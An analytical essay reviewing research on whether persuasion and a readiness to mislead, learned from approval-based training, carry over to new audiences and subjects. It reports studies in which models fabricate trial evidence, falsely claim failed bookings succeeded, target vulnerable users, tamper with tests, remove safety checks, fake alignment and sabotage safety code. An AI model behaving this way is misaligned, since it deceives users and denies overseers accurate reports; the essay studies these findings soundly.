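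Which characters were persuaded also depended on the model playing them. Characters who saw the proposal as a threat to their identity accepted it 65% of the time when Qwen3-14B played them, but only 30% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Characters who resented being pressured accepted it 37.5% of the time with Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A persuader's record with its training audience is therefore a poor guide to whom it will persuade elsewhere, although these subgroups contain too few conversations to give precise figures.

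The persuader opened about 80% of conversations by asking about the character's concerns and moved on to concrete plans later, which fits the idea of a system that works out what each reader responds to. But every persuader in the study was instructed to do this, so training may have taught it mainly to follow good advice. The audiences also shared instructions on when to accept, when to reject, and when to break off because the persuader's last few turns had added nothing new. A persuader that had learned to satisfy these rules would do well with any model that follows them, and the 75% may partly reflect how closely GPT-5.6 Luna did so.

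### Why success varies between audiences

Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader whose success with its target model rose from about 24% to over 93%. It also succeeded 83% and 79% of the time with two models it had not trained on, but only 25% of the time with a third.

A persuasive tactic should work on other audiences if it exploits something widespread, such as trust in authority, but not if it exploits one audience's quirks. By that reasoning, the first two results favour the general view and the third favours the narrow one. But the 25% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the untrained persuader would succeed with the third model. If it would succeed about 24% of the time, almost nothing carried over. If the third model is so hard to persuade that it would succeed only 2% of the time, training added 23 points, a third of what it added with the original target.

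Models differ enough for either explanation to be plausible. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, found that GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of legal decisions, cites earlier findings that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, and that persuadability also depends on the subject. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had an effect of 0.49 on one target and 0.185 on another in the same setting. Changing the setting could matter even more, since Claude Opus 4.6 had an effect of 0.57 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one setting and none in another.

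None of those comparisons involved training on a particular target, so they show how much variation a researcher should expect before considering transfer. To tell whether a learned tactic has stopped working or the new audience is hard for anyone to persuade, she would need to know how well the untrained persuader and some unrelated persuaders do with each audience. Cheng and You include the untrained persuader, and Liu and colleagues include unrelated ones. Both studies suggest that some skill carries over, and that raw success rates are a bad measure of how much.

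The order of audiences may also matter. Cheng and You trained their persuader on the model that was least persuaded before training, and its largest gain came with the model that was most persuaded. Mathematicians reading proofs are presumably harder to fool than lay readers, so a system trained on them might also go from a harder audience to an easier one. But mathematicians are harder to fool because they can check the mathematics, and a persuader that learns to get past those checks has not necessarily learned anything useful for persuading readers who never make them.

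### Pleasing a second judge

Approval training rewards a model for getting high scores, which is different from changing someone's opinion. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write instructions for another, which answered questions and was left unchanged. A judge model, Command R+, saw only the question and the answer and gave a score from 1 to 10. That score was the reward for the model writing the instructions.

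With three combinations of models, the average score rose from 7.29 to 7.93, from 7.83 to 8.18 and from 8.06 to 8.22. Alazraki and colleagues report that the method also works with a judge that had no role in training, and with new answering models. They describe it as an attack on judge models, and say that human evaluators rarely flagged the resulting answers. But the scores could also have risen because the answers were better, and better answers would also score higher with a second judge and give human evaluators no reason to flag them. Like the debate experiment, this one shows that something carried over but does not establish that it was manipulation.

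For comparison, the researchers tried some ready-made tricks on the same judge. One was to add an invented book citation to an answer, which should be a good example of a general tactic because Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found that an expert's name can sway even mathematicians. The citation changed the average score by only +0.11, +0.08 and −0.06 for the three answering models. Claiming that most people would give the answer top marks changed it by 0.04 at most. Other researchers have found that such cues do sway model judges, so their effect depends on the judge and perhaps on the wording. False authority may well carry over from one audience to another, but experimenters have to measure its effect on each one.

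### Model audiences resemble one another

The main weakness of these experiments is that the audiences are all language models. Developers train them on overlapping human writing and by similar methods, so they probably share blind spots. Switching between models may be more like switching between mathematicians than switching from a mathematician to a voter. Even on the narrow view, a trick that works on one mathematician could work on nearly all of them.

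Some weaknesses seem to be common among models and absent in people. Alazraki and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which researchers searched a vocabulary, word by word, for a phrase that would raise a judge model's score when added to an answer. The phrase also raised scores from judges not used in the search. But a test for improbable text can catch most attacks of this kind, because the additions don't look like normal writing. A mathematician would probably not give a proof a higher mark because a strange string of words followed it.

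The toy calculation shows how badly this could mislead a researcher. Besides the general cues (G), which sway everyone, suppose there are cues (M) that sway all language models and no people:

approval from a language model = G + M

approval from a person = G

If training adds 0.5 to G and 1.5 to M, approval rises by 2 from both the training audience and every other language model. A researcher who tests only language models will therefore measure 100% transfer, however many they test. Approval from people rises by 0.5, so transfer to people is only 25%.

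Real models don't seem to share every weakness, because results would vary less if they did. The experiment by Acikgoz and colleagues had a 25% success rate, and the one by Cheng and You showed a small gain with Qwen. So the objection doesn't make transfer between models meaningless. A trick that fails with a second model is unlikely to be universal, provided that other persuaders succeed with that model. Working on many models is still an easier test for a trick than working on people.

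Simulated audiences can also be harder to persuade than real ones. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) tested one persuasion method on four benchmarks, with the model DeepSeek playing the audience in each. The method succeeded between 89% and 100% of the time on three of them, but only 37% of the time on the fourth, whose characters had detailed past experiences to draw on. The underlying model can't explain the gap because it was the same in all four, but the benchmarks' different rules may explain part of it. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), both human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 succeeded far more often with real people than they would have with a strictly rational bot given the same information. Simulations could therefore exaggerate how widely a trick works and still understate how easily people are persuaded.

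### Changing the subject too

Moving from mathematicians to patients or investors would change the subject as well as the audience, but most of these studies changed only the audience. Cheng and You used the same four collections of debates throughout. Liu and colleagues wrote their test scenarios separately and gave nearly all of them high stakes, but kept to the same broad areas, such as health, finance and work. Alazraki and colleagues trained and tested on different collections of questions, but both covered many subjects, including mathematics.

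Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PersuaRL*, trained a system to sell motor insurance and then tested it on conversations about travel. With one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the full training raised a judge model's rating from 2.86 to 3.95 on insurance and from 2.41 to 2.79 on travel. The travel gain was about 35% of the insurance gain, and the figure was 33% for a second small model, Phi-3-mini.

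That looks like partial transfer, but the study never measured whether anyone was persuaded. Besides the judge's ratings, the automatic measures compared the system's replies with reference replies or checked how varied they were. All the tests used recorded conversations, so no customer, real or simulated, could respond to what the system wrote, and replies the judge rated highly may not lead customers to buy anything.

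In *GOODLIAR*, Kim and Cho used reinforcement learning to train an agent to write deceptive text that would make language models give up basic truths of mathematics or philosophy. But getting a language model to abandon an axiom is very different from getting a mathematician to accept a subtly flawed proof, and even more different from selling someone a bad pension.

A persuader could also carry misleading tactics into a new subject without being good at persuading people about it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training only for changes in belief amplifies such tactics in several areas of persuasion.

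### People in both roles

No published study appears to have trained a persuader on one group of people and then measured how well it persuades a different group. When people take part in these experiments, they have a different role. Cheng and You, for example, had 45 people read 149 conversations and assess how the audience model had responded. The participants found its changes of position broadly reasonable, which gives some support to using that model as a stand-in for a rational listener but doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded the participants themselves. Liu and colleagues did no human evaluation.

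The reading experiment by Wen and colleagues is the closest thing to a test in which both audiences are human, although they did not design it for this purpose. The readers' false positive rate rose by 24.1 points when the reward model was based on verdicts about the reading task, and by 23.5 points when it was based on Chatbot Arena users' general preferences. A model trained with a reward based on different people's opinions of different material therefore misled the readers about as much as one trained with a reward made for the task.

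This is suggestive, but the missing passages that Chandna and colleagues found affected both versions, and both may have learned little except how to sound right. The writing model also practised the reading task under both rewards, so only the source of the approval changed. Chatbot Arena users and the study's readers both judged ordinary prose, without the specialist knowledge that lets a mathematician see that a theorem doesn't apply. On the narrow view, that knowledge is the reason to expect a system trained on mathematicians to learn something different.

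## Does a readiness to mislead carry over to other subjects?

The experiments with new audiences mostly measured whether persuasion succeeded, honestly or not. To measure a system's readiness to mislead, researchers have to train it, give it a task in which nobody asks it to mislead, and see how often it does so anyway. Several groups have done roughly this, though not with mathematicians as the judges.

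### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, a study from Microsoft Research and Princeton University, uses records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor. It receives a list of the evidence and has three turns to convince a larger model, playing the juror, that the defendant is guilty. The juror can't see the list, and after each turn it states how probable it thinks guilt is. The researchers trained two prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 trials and kept 100 for testing. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

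reward = juror's final belief in guilt − juror's initial belief in guilt

The prosecutor's instructions required it to be honest about what it presented. Against a stubborn juror, who began 10% sure of guilt, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, leaving the juror about 96% sure on average. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

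In one trial, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was on the evidence list, and the trial took place before 1914, when surveillance video did not exist.

The juror accepted fabricated claims partly because its instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The stubborn juror also demanded specific, corroborated proof, which the real evidence often couldn't provide. Almost every trial before the stubborn juror eventually contained a fabrication, compared with 73% when the model trained against a neutral juror who began at 50%. A mathematician who wants a source for every step but never looks one up would create a similar incentive to fabricate.

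The reward favored both dishonest and acceptable tactics. Across 8,800 trials, the researchers compared the tactics prosecutors used with the juror's final belief, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions. Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, as were appeals to logic and some other acceptable tactics. The study also counts some fairly mild language as misconduct, such as "I urge you to update your belief", so the rise in fabrications is more informative than the rise of over 25% in the number of different forbidden tactics per trial.

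The researchers then tested the models trained as prosecutors in two roles that were not part of their training. In 211 conversations, the model played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and in 28, a nutritionist advising a patient who wanted more energy. Both models fabricated substantially more than they had before training, and Qwen3-8B's count of fabrications more than doubled.

This is good evidence that a readiness to mislead can carry over to a new subject. But the prosecutor, the seller and the nutritionist all have private information and a listener to persuade, so their tasks were similar. A system that went from writing proofs to giving health advice would face a new kind of task as well as a new subject. The nutrition conversations are also a narrow test, because they all drew on the same five facts.

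### False claims that the model doesn't recognise

A prosecutor that invents a video might be lying, or it might have lost track of what was on the list. To find out, the researchers collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. Sometimes they asked outside the trial, with the evidence in view. Other times they replayed the conversation up to the fabrication and asked the model to answer truthfully in its role as prosecutor.

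The models' fabrications became easier to recognise over training. But on a fixed set of claims, models from later in training accepted more as true. The models also made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor than outside it. Training made them fabricate more and become worse at noticing fabrications, so at least some of the fabrication was probably confusion rather than deliberate deception.

When the researchers taught the models to recognise fabrications during persuasion training, recognition became nearly perfect, but the number of forbidden tactics per trial hardly changed. Penalising the tactics cut them by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one, without significantly improving recognition. In these models, recognising a false claim and refraining from making it seem to be largely separate.

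The Old Bailey results give little support to the hope that a system good at finding errors in proofs would be reluctant to submit flawed ones. Before training, a written list of forbidden tactics reduced their use by only 6.2% in one model and 13.8% in the other, and both models soon returned to them once the reward depended only on the juror's belief. The models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew which tactics the list prohibited.

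One weakness of the study is that the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as juror and counted the fabrications. As auditor it had the evidence list, which it lacked as juror, but it could still have had some of the same blind spots. A fabrication subtle enough to look like a paraphrase of real evidence might go unnoticed in both roles, making the count too low. Human reviewers examined 30 trials and agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts, but those trials came from untrained models and models trained with penalties. None came from the models trained only to persuade, which fabricated most.

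A different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave similar results when the researchers compared ways of reducing the problem, so the findings are less likely to depend on one juror's quirks. We can't tell from this how people would respond, and a human juror would presumably object to surveillance video being used as evidence in a Victorian trial.

### Smaller effects in sales and politics

Training for approval doesn't always increase misleading claims this much. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a short biography, chose the message they preferred from each pair. El and Zou instructed the two models to stay truthful, and used another model to check each message against the product description, candidate's biography or news article it was based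 on.

The table shows the share of messages that contained false or misleading claims, for the more successful of two training methods.

| Task | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Election messages | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The largest increase, for Qwen's social media posts, was 189% in relative terms but only about three percentage points. Llama's posts became more accurate. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with only demographic facts such as age and income, disinformation in election messages didn't change on average, although misrepresentation in sales still rose.

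The contrast with the Old Bailey may come from the training. El and Zou trained their model to imitate a set of preferred messages in a single pass. The prosecutors were trained through 100 rounds of reinforcement learning against a juror instructed to believe them. The tasks also differed, since a sales pitch can succeed through tone alone, while persuading a stubborn juror takes facts.

In El and Zou's experiments, teaching a model how an audience judges messages did not reliably make its own messages more misleading. This bears on Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them. One training method taught the writer only to imitate the preferred messages. The other also taught it to predict what the simulated audience thought of each message, in effect giving it an evaluator model. The second method produced slightly more popular messages on average. With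 Qwen, it produced more disinformation on social media but less misrepresentation in sales than the first.

People, like the simulated readers, preferred the trained model's sales pitches. In a test with Llama, people chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But El and Zou measured misconduct only in the task that each model had practised, so their results can't show whether it spread from selling to politics.

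### Chatbots that hide their failures

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for whether a readiness to mislead spread between tasks. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling or drug use. Most users rewarded good advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in to the habit. Even when these vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their habits, while it advised everyone else appropriately.

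A system can learn to target people without learning what makes them vulnerable. The descriptions of the vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, so targeting them could look like a sophisticated understanding of human weakness. But when Williams and colleagues repeated the test with users who differed only in their favourite colour, the chatbot learned to give harmful advice to those who liked red, and it learned this faster than it had with descriptions of gullibility. Because any feature that predicts reward can serve this purpose, the habit would be no use with an audience whose favourite colours did not predict reward in the same way.

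Williams and colleagues note that a developer's paid evaluators are harder to target in this way, because the system usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its work. Mathematics is a partial exception, since the system can infer something about the reader from the problem. A proof about prime numbers will probably go to a number theorist, and a system could learn to write differently for number theorists than for geometers.

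Another of the tasks resembles proof writing. The chatbot tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event for a user, but the booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned in training to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of booking. A system that can't complete a proof is in much the same position if its reader penalises it when it admits a gap and may not notice one that it hides.

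Williams and colleagues also tested each trained model on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Harmful behaviour spread easily to new topics within a task, and in some cases to different tasks. For instance, training on advice about risky choices led a model to lie consistently in the booking task. Harmful behaviour spread less between other combinations of tasks. The study doesn't establish how often this would happen with real users, because the simulated users were designed to reward harmful behaviour and the booking tool never worked.

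Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. When the researchers added ordinary safety training, the therapist chatbot's scores improved but its harmful behaviour largely remained. Using another model to filter out bad conversations stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then steered users away from booking in subtler ways. A developer who tests a proof-writing system for rude or flattering answers could likewise find nothing wrong, even if the system had become more willing to conceal its failures.

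### Does cheating on a technical task spread?

The persuasion experiments all began with an audience to influence. A system might also become less honest in general after learning to cheat at an impersonal task such as programming. Researchers call the strongest form of this effect "emergent misalignment". The term comes from a 2025 finding that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being trained to write insecure code.

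In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including mathematics, health and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each set of answers. Every set of wrong answers made the model misbehave on unrelated questions, and the subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a person who needed money quickly.

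Reinforcement learning could produce the same result. The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law or cars. The model received only a number for each answer, with no malicious text to imitate, yet it became increasingly misaligned. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

To explain this, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training. They found a component that was active in all the misaligned models and named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. One reading is that the wrong answers taught the model to play a bad character, which it then played on every subject. If so, misconduct can spread even when the system has no model of its evaluator. The system doesn't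 need to learn how patients or investors think, because it already learned in pretraining how a malicious adviser talks.

Ordinary cheating had a much weaker effect. In another experiment, a version of o3-mini learned to tamper with the tests meant to check its programs, and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. An otherwise identical version trained with a stricter grader hardly ever tried to. Yet both scored 0% on the 44-question test that had exposed the malicious models, as did GPT-4o after training on examples of similar cheating.

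More specific tests did find a difference. When questions required tools that the models didn't have, the cheating models more often gave confident answers anyway. In o3-mini, these answers became more common as the cheating model trained and less common as the honest one trained. The cheating models were also more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. On questions about events after the models' knowledge cutoff, the cheating GPT-4o invented more answers, but the cheating o3-mini did not.

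Other researchers have found that training models to cheat can have wider effects. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained four models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a poem with whatever words the grader was looking for. The models then exploited graders in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders when given a choice. GPT-4.1 also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The preference for less knowledgeable graders is especially relevant here because it concerns the judge rather than any particular task. But the models learned by imitating worked examples, which teach cheating more explicitly than a mathematician's verdicts would.

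Anthropic's study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), trained a model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's actual training. The researchers first told the model about ways to cheat, in its instructions or through additional documents. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat but left problems in longer tasks where it acted on its own.

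The same study found a simple way to limit the spread, which was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. How far the misconduct spreads therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets its own behaviour. Similarly, a student who uses a trick in a puzzle contest that allows tricks has no reason to think of himself as dishonest.

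Training on bad examples can also make a model less honest on other subjects. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained open models on wrong or harmful answers and then tested their honesty elsewhere. When such answers made up only 1% of the data in an otherwise ordinary training task, honest behaviour fell by more than 20%. In simulated conversations, a model also became less honest when 10% of its users gave biased feedback. These results are more relevant to manipulation than the bank robbery is, though the bad examples were again unmistakably bad.

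In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a system trained on harmless shortcuts can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and then look for whatever satisfies the evaluator more easily than doing the task would. That lesson would apply wherever somebody judges the system's work, so this explanation favours the general view. The preference for ignorant graders fits the explanation, but OpenAI's results fit it only in part. A system that had learned such a broad lesson might be expected to invent answers about future events too, but the cheating o3-mini didn't do so more often than its twin.

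### What a mathematician's approval would reward

These studies differ in how directly the training rewarded misconduct. The OpenAI grader that rewarded inaccurate answers scored them higher than correct ones. A mathematician rewards a wrong proof only when she fails to notice that it's wrong, and she would usually have rewarded a correct one more.

To illustrate the difference, suppose again, with invented numbers, that mathematicians approve 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, and that a proof openly marked as incomplete earns nothing.

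| Source of reward | Right proof | Wrong proof presented as complete | Proof with an admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader that pays for errors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mathematician | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Proof checker | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the mathematician is the evaluator, the system gains 0.6 by replacing a wrong proof with a right one, so training pushes it to write correct proofs where it can. Where it can't, it gains 0.3 by hiding the gap instead of admitting it, whereas it would gain nothing by doing so with a proof checker. The mathematician's reward therefore teaches the system to conceal failure, but not to prefer falsehood in general.

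The best comparisons are the chatbot that couldn't make a booking and the models that answered without the necessary tools, because both acted as though they had done what the user wanted. In the experiments, this behaviour did spread from other tasks. Cheating on programming tests made models more likely to bluff about missing tools, and training on advice made a chatbot lie about bookings. On this evidence, if a readiness to mislead carries over from mathematics, it is more likely to appear as bluffing about failed tasks than as plotting against people. Such bluffing could still do real harm without any intent to manipulate, for example if a medical assistant hid its failure to find a patient's test results.

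The OpenAI researchers also trained GPT-4o directly on bad mathematics, and the results depended on who had made the mistakes. Training on wrong answers that GPT-4o had written on request caused broad misalignment. The researchers also used 5,039 naturally occurring, low-quality human answers to mathematics questions. Like the other flawed human data they tried, these answers made the standard GPT-4o misbehave broadly only when training had also made its responses somewhat incoherent.

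This suggests that a model generalizes differently from honest mistakes than from deliberate ones, even when the mathematics is wrong in both cases. But the human answers also differed from the synthetic ones in style and quality, and some of the misbehaviour may have been a sign of a damaged model. In addition, neither set of answers had gone through a round of approval.

A system trained on mathematicians' approval would fall somewhere between the two. Its first errors would mostly be honest mistakes, like those of a student who believes a false lemma. But training would then favour errors that readers miss, so the remaining ones would look more like errors hidden on purpose. The subtly wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote on request had slightly more effect than the obviously wrong ones, which is a concern if approval training produces similarly subtle errors. It is unknown whether the system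 would respond to its own filtered mistakes as it does to planted ones.

The proportion of bad examples matters too. In the invented example with 40% of proofs right, a third of the approved proofs are wrong, far more than the 1% in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the breadth of misconduct depended on the fraction of incorrect data. But their incorrect data were deliberately bad, so these figures don't show how many unnoticed errors in proofs would be too many.

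Some of the damage may be easy to repair. In the OpenAI experiments, 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Developers normally train a system on many things besides mathematics, and that might undo a bad disposition before anyone uses the system. But it may not be enough, since Anthropic's model kept misbehaving in longer tasks after safety training. Later training might also reinforce a bluffing habit. If users who ask for bookings or medical advice dislike hearing about failures as much as mathematicians dislike gaps, each new group of evaluators would again reward the system for hiding failures.

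## Does persuading the public require a model of the listener?

The general view is that the better a system models people, the better it can manipulate them. But a persuader might do just as well by saying the same convincing things to everybody. Recent experiments with human audiences help compare these possibilities.

### What made chatbots persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect of a conversation is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how many points various changes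 added to this effect.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| A reward model picks the replies (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| A reward model picks the replies (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to the participant. They gave the model the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such details and facts like age and party, and gave the details to the reward model. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than a point.

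The researchers also gave the models different instructions about strategy. Two strategies depended heavily on the listener, one by appealing to her own moral values and the other by drawing out her views before arguing. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The best instruction was to supply facts and evidence. With it, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

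Knowing what persuades people in general was still useful, though knowing about the particular person added much less. The reward model was itself a model of listeners, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone, and it helped the open models considerably.

That comparison is also incomplete, because a model given no information about the participant could still read what she wrote. The 0.43 points measure the effect of information beyond what she revealed in the conversation. A fixed 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points more than the message did. The conversation may have moved people more because the model responded to each person's doubts, or because nine minutes left room for more facts than 200 words.

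Models also tended to be less accurate in the settings where they were more persuasive. Telling one version of GPT-4o to supply facts cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. But inaccuracy itself didn't seem to make models more persuasive. A Llama model told to use fabricated information made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. False claims may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims. They can still mislead the listener, whether or not they make the argument more persuasive.

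### Debaters, canvassers and speed

Expert human persuaders are a tougher comparison, since many have years of practice at reading an audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the political topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

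| Human persuaders | Points of opinion change | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each study, was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

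Limiting the AI's message length and speed made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their sense of being understood fell by about 7.

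The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show that the claims alone were responsible. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

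The slowed-down AI still did as well as coached champions, and part of its remaining skill could come from reading the listener. The experiment explains only the AI's extra lead at full speed, which seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims might work partly because it gives a persuader a better chance of hitting on the argument that a particular listener cares about. Suppose that, for each listener, exactly one of 40 possible claims would change her mind. A persuader who knows nothing about her and picks 12 different claims at random will include the right one 30% of the time, while one who picks 37 will include it 92.5% of the time. Knowing the right claim in advance would add 70 percentage points for the first persuader but only 7.5 for the second. If persuasion works like this, speed is a substitute for a model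 of the listener, and chatbots gain little from tailoring because they can make nearly all the possible claims.

Making more claims can help persuade someone in a conversation about housing policy, because a claim that fails to impress the listener does little harm. In a proof, every extra claim gives a mathematician another chance to find an error, although a very long calculation can also hide one. A system trained on mathematicians' approval therefore wouldn't necessarily learn to make more claims.

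The amount of information an AI supplies may explain changes in opinion better than changes in action. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. The AI's instructions emphasised facts about what donations achieve, but the experiment didn't compare this with another strategy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covers 14,779 people, found that supplying information changed attitudes but found no evidence that it drove actions such as signing petitions. It also found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on behaviour.

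### A game in which saying everything fails

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose proposal A. The listener starts out preferring C, and would choose B if she knew everything. She will choose A only if she learns two particular facts and not too many others. The persuader therefore has to know what she knows and what she values. In some games the persuader can see this information, and in others the persuader has to ask or guess.

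The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Listener | o3, hidden | o3, shown | People, hidden | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People acting on assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People acting on their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and disclosed about twice as many facts. This might reflect a weakness in planning rather than in understanding other minds. With human listeners, o3 asked less than one question per game on average, yet succeeded about half the time. People volunteer information that the bot did not, and they can respond to rhetoric that has no effect on the bot.

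So o3 could persuade people without the careful inference that the bot required. But the bottom row also supports tailoring, since o3's success rose from 43% to 94% when it could see the listener's answers to a few survey questions. These figures come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference was not significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

Rhetoric alone rarely sways a careful mathematician, who is in this way more like the bot than the human listeners. Training on such readers might teach a system to choose what to reveal, the skill o3 seemed to lack. That skill would be most useful with listeners who are hard to persuade in other ways, which many people are not.

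### Where tailoring worked

Other studies have found clearer benefits from tailoring. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 in short online debates, sometimes giving it personal information about its opponent. With that information, it out-persuaded human debaters in roughly two-thirds of trials, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025). *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the same information didn't help the human debaters. One possible reason is that people have little opportunity to use it in a timed debate.

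The type of information may matter too. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality or political ideology. These messages influenced people more than untailored ones did, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that tailoring needs psychological detail, such as personality traits or moral values, to be effective. If so, a model given only someone's age and party has too little information to tailor messages effectively.

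But tailoring can seem more effective in simulation than it is with real people. In one study the survey mentions, simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real people's behaviour did not change significantly. The evidence is also thin, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly tested personalisation.

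### The added effect of mathematical training

If the public is persuaded mostly by dense, confident, well-organised argument, training on mathematicians could make a system more persuasive without giving it a model of the evaluator. For example, it might learn to set out an argument in clear steps and support each one with a fact or a citation. Persuasion would then transfer, as the general view holds, but for a different reason.

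The same evidence also helps the narrow view. Current systems already argue fluently and supply facts faster than any human expert, so there may be little left for mathematicians to teach them. A test of a finished system can't settle this, because it measures everything the system has learned. The quantity that matters is the added effect of the mathematical training:

added effect = persuasion of lay people after the training − persuasion of lay people by the same system before it

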